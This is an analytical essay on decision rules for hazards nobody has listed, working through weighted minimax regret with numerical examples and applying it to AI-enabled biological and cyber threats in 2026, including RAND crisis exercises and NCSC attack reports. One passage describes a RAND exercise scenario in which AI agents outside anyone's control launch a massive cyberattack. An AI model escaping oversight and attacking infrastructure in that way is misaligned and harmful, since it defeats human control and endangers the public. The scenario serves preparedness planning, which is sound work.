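Leonard Savage illustrated decision theory with an omelette. A cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may have gone bad. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Savage's example has two states of the world, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, adds that the egg might be hollow. If the cook breaks a hollow egg into the bowl, she gets neither the six-egg omelette expected from a good egg nor the five spoiled eggs expected from a rotten one.

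A government that compares only named dangers also leaves unlisted ones out of its table. In November 2026 Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski proposed a partial remedy. In their method, a planner gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 and can include a state that nobody has described.

### Why an unlisted hazard has no column

Machina requires that no two states on a list can occur together, that one of them must occur, and that the chooser's action must not affect which one does. The second requirement is the hardest to meet, and some theorists think it impossible. To apply the theory, the analyst must also know what every action would lead to in every state. Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description so complete that anyone who knew it to be true would know the consequences of each action.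 Nobody can write such a description of a hazard that no one has thought of, so the analyst has no losses to enter and leaves the column out, which has the same effect as declaring the hazard impossible.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* links this gap to what philosophers of science call unconceived alternatives, theories that would fit the evidence but that nobody has proposed. John Stuart Mill recognized this possibility in the nineteenth century, when he wrote of hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

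The economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent faced the problem in 2005, when they modelled how the US Federal Reserve might have weighed three rival theories of inflation. Their model needed a probability for each theory at the end of 1959, before anyone had developed two of them, so they assigned 0.01 to each of those two. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the November paper by Dominitz and Manski, suggests that in 1959 both theories belonged in a residual state, its term for everything not on the list.

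### Earlier attempts

Machina's own remedy is to add a final state, labelled something like "none of the above", with "a very ill-defined consequence". The third column of the loss table is such a state, but its losses are definite because the example assumes them.

Economists who study contracts face a similar difficulty, since two parties cannot write terms for an event that neither foresees. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this need not make the contract less effective if the parties can attach probabilities to their future payoffs. For example, a government and a vaccine maker might agree on who pays what in an emergency without naming the virus, but both would still need to attach probabilities to what the emergency would cost them.

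*Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a related approach to describe how people make decisions when they know that their model of cause and effect may be incomplete. They value an action at a weighted average of its expected value under the models they know and a single value they assign to unknown outcomes. A health ministry would have to estimate how good or bad those unknown outcomes are on average, which seems at least as hard as estimating their probability.

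Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, start from experience instead. A planner who has repeatedly met hazards she had not considered has good reason to believe there are more, even though she can't say what they are. This belief gives her no probabilities, so she can't include surprises in an expected-value calculation, but she can use it to rule out some options beforehand.

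In Grant and Quiggin's main example, a project looks profitable but may carry an environmental hazard that only a study would reveal. A planner who hasn't thought of such a hazard sees no benefit in the study and approves the project. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, she must reject any plan that a surprise could make worse than a secure option, such as leaving things as they are. Taken literally, this rule forbids even the study, because if the study finds a hazard and she cancels the project, she has lost the money spent on the study. They find this perverse. Their modified form of the principle allows a plan that is open to surprises, provided that a fallback limits the loss.

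Suppose the project is worth 10 on the known facts and the study costs 2. The planner gains 8 if the study finds nothing alarming and loses 2 if she has to cancel, so on average she comes out ahead if the chance of a bad surprise is below 80%. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that, when such a fallback exists, the modified form does better than the strong form if that chance is below 50%. Their later paper, *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, gives axioms for this procedure of excluding options first and calculating afterwards.

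Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that their principle depends on having a secure option. The choice between generic preparedness (G) and bets on both named dangers (AB) has none. Rejecting a project removes its hazards, but an unlisted hazard in the worked example arrives whatever the government does, and a government that buys nothing loses 100. The principle is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to permit a risky activity, where Grant and Quiggin read it as placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

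### Weights that need not add up to one

Dominitz and Manski take the phrase "degree of membership" from fuzzy set theory, in which something can partly belong to a set. On an ordinary list, a state has a weight of 1 if it is possible and 0 if it is not. Dominitz and Manski let the planner choose any weight in between. The weights do not have to add to 1, so she can raise the weight of one state without changing the others.

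To use the weights with minimax regret, the planner multiplies each regret by the weight of its state. If r(c, s) is the regret of action c in state s, and μ(s) is the weight of that state, she picks the action with the smallest value of

R(c) = max over all states s of μ(s) × r(c, s)

With equal weights this is ordinary minimax regret.

Dominitz and Manski apply the formula to a doctor who must either watch a patient or treat aggressively. Suppose an untreated patient scores 1 if well and 0 if ill, while a treated patient scores 0.8 either way because treatment cures the illness but has side effects. Watching is better if the chance of illness is below 20%. The doctor thinks the chance is either 10% or 50%. Watching has a regret of 0.3 if the chance is 50%, and treating has a regret of 0.1 if it is 10%, so ordinary minimax regret selects treatment. If the doctor gives the 50% figure a weight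 of only 0.2, the weighted regret of watching falls to 0.06 and the doctor watches instead.

They propose three conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- It should not rank an action above another that dominates it.
- Outcomes in a state with zero weight should not affect the choice.
- If the planner already chooses the best action for some state, giving that state more weight should not make her switch to an action that is worse in it.

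Weighted minimax regret meets all three.

The formula is less new than the idea behind it. Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) had already multiplied regrets by weights between 0 and 1 that need not sum to one. It attached the weights to rival probability distributions, but its rule becomes the formula above if each distribution assigns probability 1 to a different state. Dominitz and Manski do not cite it, and write that they know of no earlier research on degrees of membership in the list of states. Their clearer innovation is the treatment of the unlisted state, whose outcomes they bound without assigning probabilities.

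### The trouble with weighted maximin

Dominitz and Manski also tried to weight maximin by multiplying each outcome by the weight of its state before comparing the worst results. When outcomes are positive numbers, this breaks the second condition. A state that the planner considers impossible has a weight of zero, so every action's weighted outcome in that state is zero. Because zero is lower than any positive outcome, that state becomes the worst case for every action, and all the actions tie.

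When the weight is small, the choice of plan also depends on whether the government counts what it has left or what it has lost, although the facts are the same. Suppose it starts with 200 units and counts what it has left. Against the unlisted hazard, G leaves 135 and AB leaves 80. A weight of 0.01 reduces these to 1.35 and 0.8, which are the worst results for both plans, so G wins, as it does at every weight above zero. If the government counts its losses instead, AB wins until the weight reaches 0.54.

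Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, use a version of maximin that divides by the weight. This makes a low-confidence possibility look better, so it is less likely to be the worst case. They also exclude possibilities below a minimum level of confidence.

Weighted maximin can also break the third condition. Suppose plan X yields 40 in one state and 10 in another, while plan Y yields 30 and 20. If the first state has a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1, the worst weighted results are 4 for X and 3 for Y, so the planner chooses X. If the weight of the first state rises to 1, the worst results become 10 for X and 20 for Y, and she switches to Y even though X is better in the state that gained weight.

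Dominitz and Manski's example of this failure contains a slip, because it needs a negative outcome to rise when its weight increases, whereas a larger weight lowers it. If the planner measures everything as losses, weighted maximin meets all three conditions, apart from ties. The stronger objection to weighted maximin is that the choice it recommends depends on where she places zero. Regret avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves all the regrets unchanged.

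### A state whose outcomes are only bounded

For the unlisted hazard, the planner does not need to know the loss from each action. She specifies a range of outcomes she considers possible, which Dominitz and Manski write as Ω, and a single weight w. She then finds the largest regret that each action could have anywhere in the range:

R(c) = the greater of [max over named states of μ(s) × r(c, s)] and [w × max over Ω of r(c, ω)]

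Dominitz and Manski call this a problem of "partially known unknowns". The planner could instead treat each outcome in the range as a separate state, but would then need a weight for each. They admit that even a single weight may be hard to supply.

In the worked example, danger A, danger B and the quiet year each have a weight of 1, and the unlisted hazard has a weight of w. In the first case, the unlisted hazard would do 100 units of damage and generic measures would halve it, as in the original table. G's largest regret is still 45. AB's weighted regrets are 10 for each named danger, 20 for a quiet year and 55w for the unlisted hazard, so its largest is the greater of 20 and 55w. G is the better choice only if w is above 45/55, or about 0.82.

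The answer changes greatly if the unlisted hazard could do 1,000 units of damage. Losses would then be 515 under G and 1,020 under AB, so AB's regret is 505 and G is the better choice once w exceeds 0.09. If generic measures do nothing against the hazard, G wastes 15 and AB wastes 20, so AB's regret is only 20 however much damage the hazard does, and AB is the better choice at every w.

What matters is P, the most damage that generic measures might prevent. When P is at least 15, AB's regret against the unlisted hazard is P + 5, so G wins if

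w > 45 / (P + 5)

The table gives the value that w must exceed for G to win.

| Damage from the unlisted hazard | Generic measures prevent nothing | They prevent up to 20% | They prevent up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | AB always wins | AB always wins | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | AB always wins | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | AB always wins | 0.02 | 0.009 |

Only the ratios between the weights matter. If the planner halves the weights of A and B but leaves the quiet year's weight at 1, the first threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.41.

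A government that can afford all three measures, at a cost of 35, should rarely limit its choice to G or AB. The combination's largest regret is 35, which occurs in a quiet year and is lower than G's largest regret at every w. It also beats AB once w exceeds 0.64, and this threshold falls to 0.07 if the hazard could do 1,000 units of damage.

### When the formula recommends precaution

Dominitz and Manski use the unlisted state to restate Grant and Quiggin's case for the safe option. Suppose one plan does better against every listed hazard but is open to nasty surprises, and another is safer. If the safer plan does at least as well as the first against the unlisted hazard, then under weighted minimax regret the planner should switch to it when w times its largest possible advantage against that hazard exceeds its largest weighted regret on the list.

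A planner who adds up weighted outcomes needs to know much more than one who compares regrets. Suppose the unlisted hazard does 1,000 units of damage and generic measures prevent between none and half of it. G's advantage over AB is then between 5 and 505. Over the three named states, AB is ahead by a total of 65. AB is certain to stay ahead only if 505w is below 65, so w must be less than about 0.13. If w is higher, the planner cannot rank the two plans without knowing how well generic measures work. Weighted minimax regret can still rank them, because AB's largest regret comes from the top of the range.

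This is convenient, but it makes the advice depend heavily on the top of the range. A ministry that has no idea whether masks and hospital beds would prevent none of the damage or half of it gets the same advice as one that is certain they would prevent half. Anyone who wants G to win need only argue that generic measures might work well against something enormous. If the ministry sets no upper limit on the damage and thinks that generic measures might prevent even 1% of it, G wins whatever weight above zero it chooses.

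G also comes out best under the formula only because the planner has ruled out the possibility that a bet on a listed hazard protects against an unlisted one. Research on MERS helped with the Covid-19 vaccines, so a bet on A might protect against an unlisted relative. Suppose the unlisted hazard does 1,000 units of damage, and either generic measures or one of the two bets would halve it, but nobody knows which. G and AB then have the same largest regret against it, 505. Doing nothing has a regret of 490, because it costs nothing and any other plan might also prove useless. Once w is above about 0.16, the government should do nothing under weighted minimax regret. The case for G therefore needs evidence from outside the formula that generic measures are more likely than specific ones to help against unfamiliar hazards, or at least could help more.

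Weighting the regrets does not stop a rejected option from changing the choice, either. If the exclusive bet on danger A is available, G's largest regret rises to 60. If the unlisted hazard does 100 units of damage, G then can't beat AB at any w. If it does 1,000, the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.12. This would probably not trouble Dominitz and Manski, who want to improve actual decisions and do not value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. A ministry choosing among options that suppliers have proposed has more reason to worry.

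### Is the weight a probability under another name?

Dominitz and Manski describe how a Bayesian can accept that the weights need not sum to one and still call them probabilities. The planner treats w as the probability that the unlisted state is possible, not the probability that it occurs. For example, she might be 80% sure that her list of three states is complete and 20% sure that it is missing one. Each named state is then certain to be possible and the unlisted one has a 20% chance of being possible, so the weights sum to 3.2.

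Part of the proposal is also equivalent to an expected-value calculation. As Dominitz and Manski point out, if the planner adds up weighted outcomes over a finite list, she can divide each weight by the total to get probabilities that lead to the same choice. In the worked example, giving equal weights to A, B and the quiet year would amount to treating all three as equally likely.

Weighted minimax regret differs from a Bayesian approach, though not in the simplest cases. Suppose the only options are G and AB, and the only states are danger A and the original unlisted hazard, with damage of 100. G has a regret of 35 under danger A, and AB has a regret of 55 under the unlisted hazard. If w is the weight on regret under the unlisted hazard, G wins when 55w is more than 35. A Bayesian would choose G if the probability of the unlisted hazard, divided by the probability of A, were more than 35/55,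 so w plays the same role as that ratio. If a minister can't say whether the unlisted hazard is half as likely as danger A, there is no obvious reason why choosing w would be any easier.

The two approaches respond differently when a listed danger is split into more states. Suppose officials split danger A into two strains, both covered by the same vaccine, and give each strain a weight of 1. If the unlisted hazard could do 1,000 units of damage and generic measures would halve it, the threshold under weighted minimax regret stays at 0.09, because the largest regrets have not changed. For a planner who adds up weighted outcomes, it rises from 0.13 to 0.20, because AB now gets credit for A twice. A careful Bayesian would avoid this by dividing A's probability between the strains, but a busy ministry with a growing risk register might not. Halpern and Leung similarly accept that people can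 turn a finite set of their weights into probabilities, and say the difference lies in how the decision maker then uses them.

Dominitz and Manski answer the Bayesian that decision theory should also serve people who cannot form credible probabilities. In their earlier paper on artificial superintelligence, they criticise what Manski had already named "incredible certitude", drawing strong conclusions from assumptions that lack credibility. They apply the term to a method that requires researchers to state probabilities even when they have little credible basis for them. This is a good reason not to demand a full set of probabilities for A, B, a quiet year and everything else. It is a weaker defence of w, because a weight chosen without evidence is no more credible than a probability chosen the same way. The planner does have fewer numbers to invent, and she can see from the thresholds how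 precise they must be. For example, if the unlisted hazard does at most 100 units of damage, a government that sets w anywhere below 0.8 should buy AB.

Evidence about the weights would help, but it is hard to see where to get it. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has dropped 1,000 cupcakes, and either one or ten are broken. If both possibilities start with a weight of 1 and the first 100 cupcakes turn out to be intact, the weight on ten falls to about 0.39, because that observation is less likely if ten are broken. A ministry cannot update w this way unless it knows how likely its observations would be if an unlisted hazard existed, and nobody can calculate that for a hazard without a description. Dominitz and Manski go further and say that sample data should not change the weights at all under the statistical framework they use for minimax regret.

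Dominitz and Manski have not yet tested whether decision makers can supply the weights, which they regard as the main open question. They plan to ask real decision makers for degrees of membership and study how those people form and use them. The name "degree of membership" may make this harder. Dominitz and Manski rejected "possibility", "credibility" and "realism" because people disagree about what those words mean, but an official who has to choose between 0.05 and 0.2 needs some interpretation of the number. An analyst could ask the official how large a regret from an unlisted hazard would be as bad as a regret of 45 from danger A. An answer of 500 implies a w of 0.09, which is almost exactly where the choice between G and AB changes in the example with 1,000 units of damage.

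## AI-enabled dangers in 2026: exercises on a designed virus and real cyberattacks

A planner needs evidence to decide how much weight to give unlisted hazards. In April 2026, RAND published the results of ten exercises in which officials and experts responded to an imaginary pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. From September, British officials saw a marked rise in real AI-assisted cyberattacks. The exercises show what experienced people think they would need in such a pandemic, while the attacks show how well existing precautions work in practice.

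### Ten groups and one pandemic

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a designed virus escapes by accident and spreads around the world while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 participants, about twelve in each exercise, were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

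The exercises belong to a series on crises caused by advanced AI. Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. Some groups play senior members of the US National Security Council, while others draw on their own experience. They discuss reports about an unfolding crisis and recommend a response, then receive new information and decide again. In the scenario Smith and colleagues ran, a massive cyberattack hits the United States, and about a week later in game time the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are behind it.

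RAND chose games because nobody yet knows which factors would matter most in such a crisis. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on artificial general intelligence to develop mainly through responses to crises, so they ask which judgements officials will struggle with and which capabilities and plans those officials will wish they had.

Robust decision making (RDM) varies the future, whereas every run of this exercise presents the same future to different players. Ten runs can show how much experts disagree about one pandemic, but not how likely that pandemic is or whether the measures they want would help in a different one. The exercise ends with the players' recommendation, so it also can't show how much damage any measure would prevent. Smith and colleagues won't judge which policies are best until they have enough runs to look for trends.

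### What the players had to judge

What participants recommended depended on how they judged a few disputed issues. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. In the worked example, this is largely a disagreement about m, the share of damage that comes from listed dangers. Vaccines matched to known pathogens keep their value if AI mainly helps people misuse those pathogens, but if AI leads to new ones, both m and the value of the vaccines fall.

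Participants also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups most likely to misuse them. This is the same choice between generic and specific measures, applied to prevention. Restricting a model hinders every group that would have used it, including those unknown to intelligence agencies, but it also hinders honest scientists. Watching known groups avoids that problem but does nothing about unknown ones. The other disputes were about when to escalate or threaten retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

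The scenario also violates the loss table's assumption that at most one danger strikes at a time. Suppose A and B strike together and each does 100 units of damage. Bets on both (AB) keep the total loss to 40, while generic preparedness (G) prevents only half of the 200 units and loses 115 in total. G's largest regret rises from 45 to 75, and AB becomes the minimax regret choice with a largest regret of 55. If the planners also add a state in which two unlisted hazards strike together, AB's largest regret rises to 105 and G becomes the minimax regret choice again. Governments that expect one crisis to encourage another should therefore consider which combinations of dangers to list, as well as which single dangers.

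Participants in the virus exercises most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence, and a way to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities. Players in the cyberattack scenario wanted to identify attackers quickly, because they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also asked for secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

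Each scenario led to a list of needs suited to it, so a need that recurs across several scenarios is a better candidate for generic preparedness. Rapid analysis of AI threats came up in the cyberattack scenario and, according to Girven, in another about a Chinese crash programme to build artificial general intelligence. Requests for response plans are weaker evidence because the researchers set out to collect them.

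### Sorting the proposed measures

An August 2026 RAND report recommends nine further measures, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises as managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI capabilities in biology are advancing very fast, but that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also suggests checks before companies synthesise DNA.

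RAND's Meselson Center recommends two physical defences: stockpiling enough reusable respirators for workers in vital jobs, and cleaning the air in vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour. It also proposes large-scale genetic sequencing of aircraft wastewater at ten major international airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. For the most demanding conditions, it suggests building and testing prototypes of protected zones.

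The table sorts some of these measures by what they do in the worked example. "Option-creating" measures prevent little damage themselves but make a later response faster or better.

| Measure | Type | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators and clean air | Generic | Help only against dangers in the air |
| Backup systems and secure communications | Generic | Protect services, not people's health |
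| Limits on access to the riskiest biological data | Generic | No help once an outbreak has begun |
| Watching a known hostile group | Specific | Misses groups nobody has identified |
| A vaccine matched to one virus | Specific | Little or no help against other viruses |
| Sequencing wastewater and swabs | Option-creating | Worth little if nobody acts on a warning |
| Prototype protected zones | Option-creating | Somebody still has to build the rest |
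| Response plans | Option-creating | May not suit a crisis nobody imagined |

Few of the measures are specific to one named virus, probably because the scenarios give the players no reason to single one out. If the players had known that a particular pathogen was likely, they might have put a vaccine first. Their preferences therefore depend partly on not knowing m, and should not persuade someone with good reason to think m is high.

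Surveillance illustrates how an option-creating measure gets its value. In the earlier example of damage spread over 24 months, a countermeasure that took 12 months to reach everyone prevented 45% of the remaining damage, so s was 0.45. A warning one month earlier raises s to about 0.49, which prevents another 1.9 of the 50 units of damage that G leaves. If no countermeasure is possible, the warning prevents no damage in this calculation.

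Real outbreaks grow, though, so an early warning is probably worth more than that. If cases double every week, a warning four weeks earlier comes when the outbreak is one-sixteenth the size, and health workers might contain it without a vaccine. With a warning, people also know when to put on the respirators. CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) counts its 100 days from the identification of a new virus, so any weeks in which the virus spreads unnoticed are in addition to the 100 days.

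Officials must also decide how strong a warning has to be before they act. Participants in the workshop behind RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended "if–then" thresholds, at which a measurable sign of danger triggers an agreed response even when nobody can quantify the full risk. These thresholds resemble the California water agency's regular checks on supply and demand. They work best when the danger gives a measurable sign in advance, which an unlisted hazard may not.

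Several of these proposals come from expert discussions that RAND organized. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, for example, reports on a January 2026 workshop of 22 people. Agreement within such groups is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked independently.

### Can preparedness deter an attack?

The August report treats public health preparedness partly as deterrence. An attacker who expects a weak effect has less reason to attack. Deterrence could add a good deal to the value of G. With a 50% chance of danger, G's expected loss is 40. If buying G reduces that chance to 40%, its expected loss falls to 35, even though the respirators and hospital beds work no better.

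Deterrence doesn't fit easily into a loss table, because it breaks Machina's rule that an action must not affect which state occurs. It also favours generic measures, which the table doesn't show. A government that visibly prepares against A and B may persuade an attacker to use something else, whereas respirators and clean air protect against a wider range of airborne weapons. But deterrence would not have helped in RAND's exercises, where the virus escaped by accident, because it works only on people who intend harm.

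### Resilience as a hedge

RAND researchers have also argued more broadly for measures that would help whatever happens with AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresees, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

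Jackson concludes that damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of life, and that countries should compare their gains from AI after subtracting the damage. A country that adopts advanced AI later but suffers fewer losses could eventually overtake the leader.

Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year to any country that adopts it. One country starts two years early and loses 40 units a year to accidents and misuse, while its more resilient rival loses only 20. The rival's total gains catch up eight years after the first country starts, or ten years if its resilience costs 5 units a year. But if AI turns out to be fairly safe, and the annual losses are only 5 and 2 units, the rival never catches up, because its resilience costs more than it saves.

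So spending on resilience is not worthwhile in every future. Jackson allows for this, writing that resilience may mainly protect margins in relatively favourable futures, but may determine whether organisations or even countries survive in worse ones. Resilience is therefore a hedge, much like G, which wastes 15 units in a quiet year. Jackson illustrates the argument with four hypothetical futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. All four assume large benefits from AI and vary only the risks, so they cannot show whether the same spending would make sense if AI proved disappointing.

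In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are more concerned with war. They worry about an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence, driven by the belief that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their answer draws on the Cold War, when each superpower had less to fear from a surprise attack if its forces could survive one. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' military uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

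Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two aims, both found in the decision methods. The first is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, which is close to the thinking behind maximin. The second is to keep as many long-term choices open as possible, which is the purpose of a real option. Both aims still need a limit on spending. The American vaccine centres also kept options open, but the government found them hard to maintain and even harder to use.

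Measures that are useful in ordinary years come closer to being worthwhile in any future. Clean air in workplaces, for instance, should prevent some ordinary winter infections. If G saves 5 units a year in this way, the value of m above which AB beats it rises from 0.61 to 0.67. If G saves 15, its savings cover its cost before any danger arrives, so it dominates doing nothing, and the threshold rises to 0.78.

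### The attacks that arrived

In September 2026, it was still unclear whether AI would cause a large increase in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected such a rise, because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders.

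Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the attacks as fast and cheap. The agency's main finding was that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, as the title of its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), states. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the exploited weaknesses was new. AI let attackers search for them more quickly and thoroughly, at low cost. The agency said that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

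This is evidence for generic measures, since the same good habits protect an organisation against many attackers and many kinds of attack. But it doesn't mean that g, the fraction of damage that generic measures prevent, is close to 1. The agency can report only on attacks that somebody noticed. Current AI attack software is easy to detect, as Martin notes, and future versions may be stealthier. The attacks that good practice wouldn't stop may also be the least likely to appear in the agency's evidence.

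A precaution also has to be in place to prevent anything. Suppose good practice stops 95% of attacks, but only half of organisations follow it. If attacks are spread evenly, g is about 0.48. If attackers look for easy targets and 80% of attacks hit the half that don't follow it, g is 0.19. A ministry can buy hospital beds itself, but a government that wants good cybersecurity depends on thousands of companies doing tedious work.

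Help after an attack is also a generic measure, and it can run out. According to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, some security firms cannot take on every organisation that asks for help, though not everyone in the industry agrees that there is a shortage. The worked example assumes that generic measures halve the damage regardless of demand. If twice as many victims need help as the responders can handle, and half of them get none, g falls from 0.5 to 0.25. AB then beats G once m exceeds 0.33, instead of 0.61. Spare capacity that would help against any single danger may not be enough if AI produces many incidents at once.

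### Too many known weaknesses

The NCSC's evidence supports generic measures, which is puzzling given the finding that the weaknesses were familiar. If nearly all the damage comes from known weaknesses, m is close to 1, and specific measures are better according to the formula for m.

The number of known weaknesses explains this. The formula compares G with bets on only two named dangers, and G beats a full set of bets once there are six dangers. With 1,000 weaknesses, each fix would have to cost less than 0.055 units for fixing them all to compete with G, even if the list were complete.

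Software patches are specific measures in this sense, since each closes a particular flaw. AI can help find flaws before attackers do, which moves them from unlisted to listed, but somebody still has to write, test and install a fix for each one. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, both m and the backlog grow. A published flaw without a fix may be more dangerous than one nobody knew about.

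Fixing most known weaknesses is less useful when attackers can easily search for all of them. Suppose an organisation has 20 known weaknesses, and each has a 95% chance, independently of the others, of being fixed in time. An attacker who can check only three has a 14% chance of finding one open. Against the same defences, an attacker who checks all 20 has a 64% chance. General precautions, such as limiting what an intruder can reach and keeping good backups, still help when a fix is missing.

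But good practice also has limits. At the start of December, two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no planted flaw, which suggests that the models found a way in that its designers had not prepared. NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The attacks seen in autumn may therefore be a poor guide to m in 2027.

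The NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies. Reducing exposure is a generic defence, because a system that outsiders cannot reach is safer even from flaws that nobody has found. The ability to patch within hours is closer to a real option. An organisation pays for staff, testing and a reliable list of its own software before it knows which flaw will matter, then uses them when a fix becomes available. Like a vaccine factory, this option loses much of its value if nobody practises using it.

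### How AI could change the worked example

AI can push most of the numbers in the example in either direction.

| Number | Change that makes preparation harder | Change that makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| m, the share of damage from listed dangers | AI helps create hazards nobody has named | AI identifies hazards before they strike |
| n, the number of listed dangers | AI finds flaws faster than people fix them | AI makes each fix cheaper |
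| g, the fraction that generic measures prevent | Many incidents overload the same responders | Automated defences improve |
| s, the fraction of remaining damage that a later countermeasure prevents | Attacks do their damage faster | Countermeasures arrive sooner |
| p, the chance of danger | More people become able to attack | Better defences deter some of them |

The evidence is stronger for some entries than for others. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. In biology, the August RAND report warns that AI widens the range of people who might be able to make a weapon, from individuals to groups with government backing. Both judgements bear more on p and the speed of attacks than on m. Chismon also considers automated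 defences too immature to rely on, so a rise in g has less support, at least for now.

Suppose AI lowers m from 0.7 to 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged. AB's loss if danger comes rises from 57 to 75, so G, whose loss is always 65, becomes the better choice. The plan that adds a right to build a countermeasure later (G+) is less sensitive to m. Suppose s is 0.6 for listed dangers and 0.3 for unlisted ones, because scientists know less about the unlisted ones. With a 50% chance of danger, the same fall in m lowers the value of the right from about 7.8 to 6.3, still above its price of 4.

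G+ does worse against faster attacks. With an eight-month delay and damage spread over 24 months, s was 0.6, which makes the right worth 10 units at a 50% chance of danger. If the same damage occurs over only 12 months, s falls to 0.3 and the right is worth 2.5, less than its price. Delivering the countermeasure a month sooner would raise the right's value to 4.4, just enough to make it worth buying. If defenders could also cut the delay to four months, s would return to 0.6, because it depends on the ratio of the delay to the duration of the damage.

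AI's progress in protein design gives some reason to hope for shorter delays. In August, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, which Axios calls an important step in drug development. A protein that attaches to part of a virus might become the basis of a treatment, but it would still need to be tested for safety and effectiveness, then manufactured and delivered.

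The benefit of faster design depends on how long design took before. Suppose a countermeasure takes 12 months to reach everyone, including two for design, and the damage lasts 24 months. Eliminating the design time raises s from 0.45 to 0.53. Halving the other ten months instead raises it to 0.64. A government that wants to benefit from AI-designed drugs may therefore get more for its money from trial networks and factories than from better design software, at least once design takes only a few weeks.

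The same progress could also lower m. Anthropic warned that without strong safeguards, such research abilities could help people develop biological weapons, and it does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model. Guerra favours tiered access, which would let only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. This policy is meant to raise s without lowering m. Its success depends on defenders getting access before attackers find a substitute. Guerra is more worried about openly available tools and data than about those that companies already keep private.

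### The methods in AI policy

AI policy has so far made little use of formal risk methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found that the well-established literature on risk management, safety engineering and hazard analysis has been applied comparatively little to the most advanced AI systems. Some researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation. The review covers risk management in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the use of minimax regret, RDM, info-gap analysis and real options.

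It does explain why such methods might be useful. Product-safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but scientists have not reached a stable consensus on advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their AI systems. Without such a list, a company can't build a loss table or tell which hazards it has left out. The review warns that finding few open problems in an area may mean that researchers understand it too poorly to identify them, and a short list of hazards could mislead planners in the same way.

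*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) more directly recommends RDM, because AI companies, governments and infrastructure operators may not be able to agree on probabilities. The companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain much less on how these groups would respond together if prevention failed. The policies also treat hazards separately, so a cyberattack that weakened safety controls in biological laboratories, for example, might not clearly fall under any company's existing triggers.

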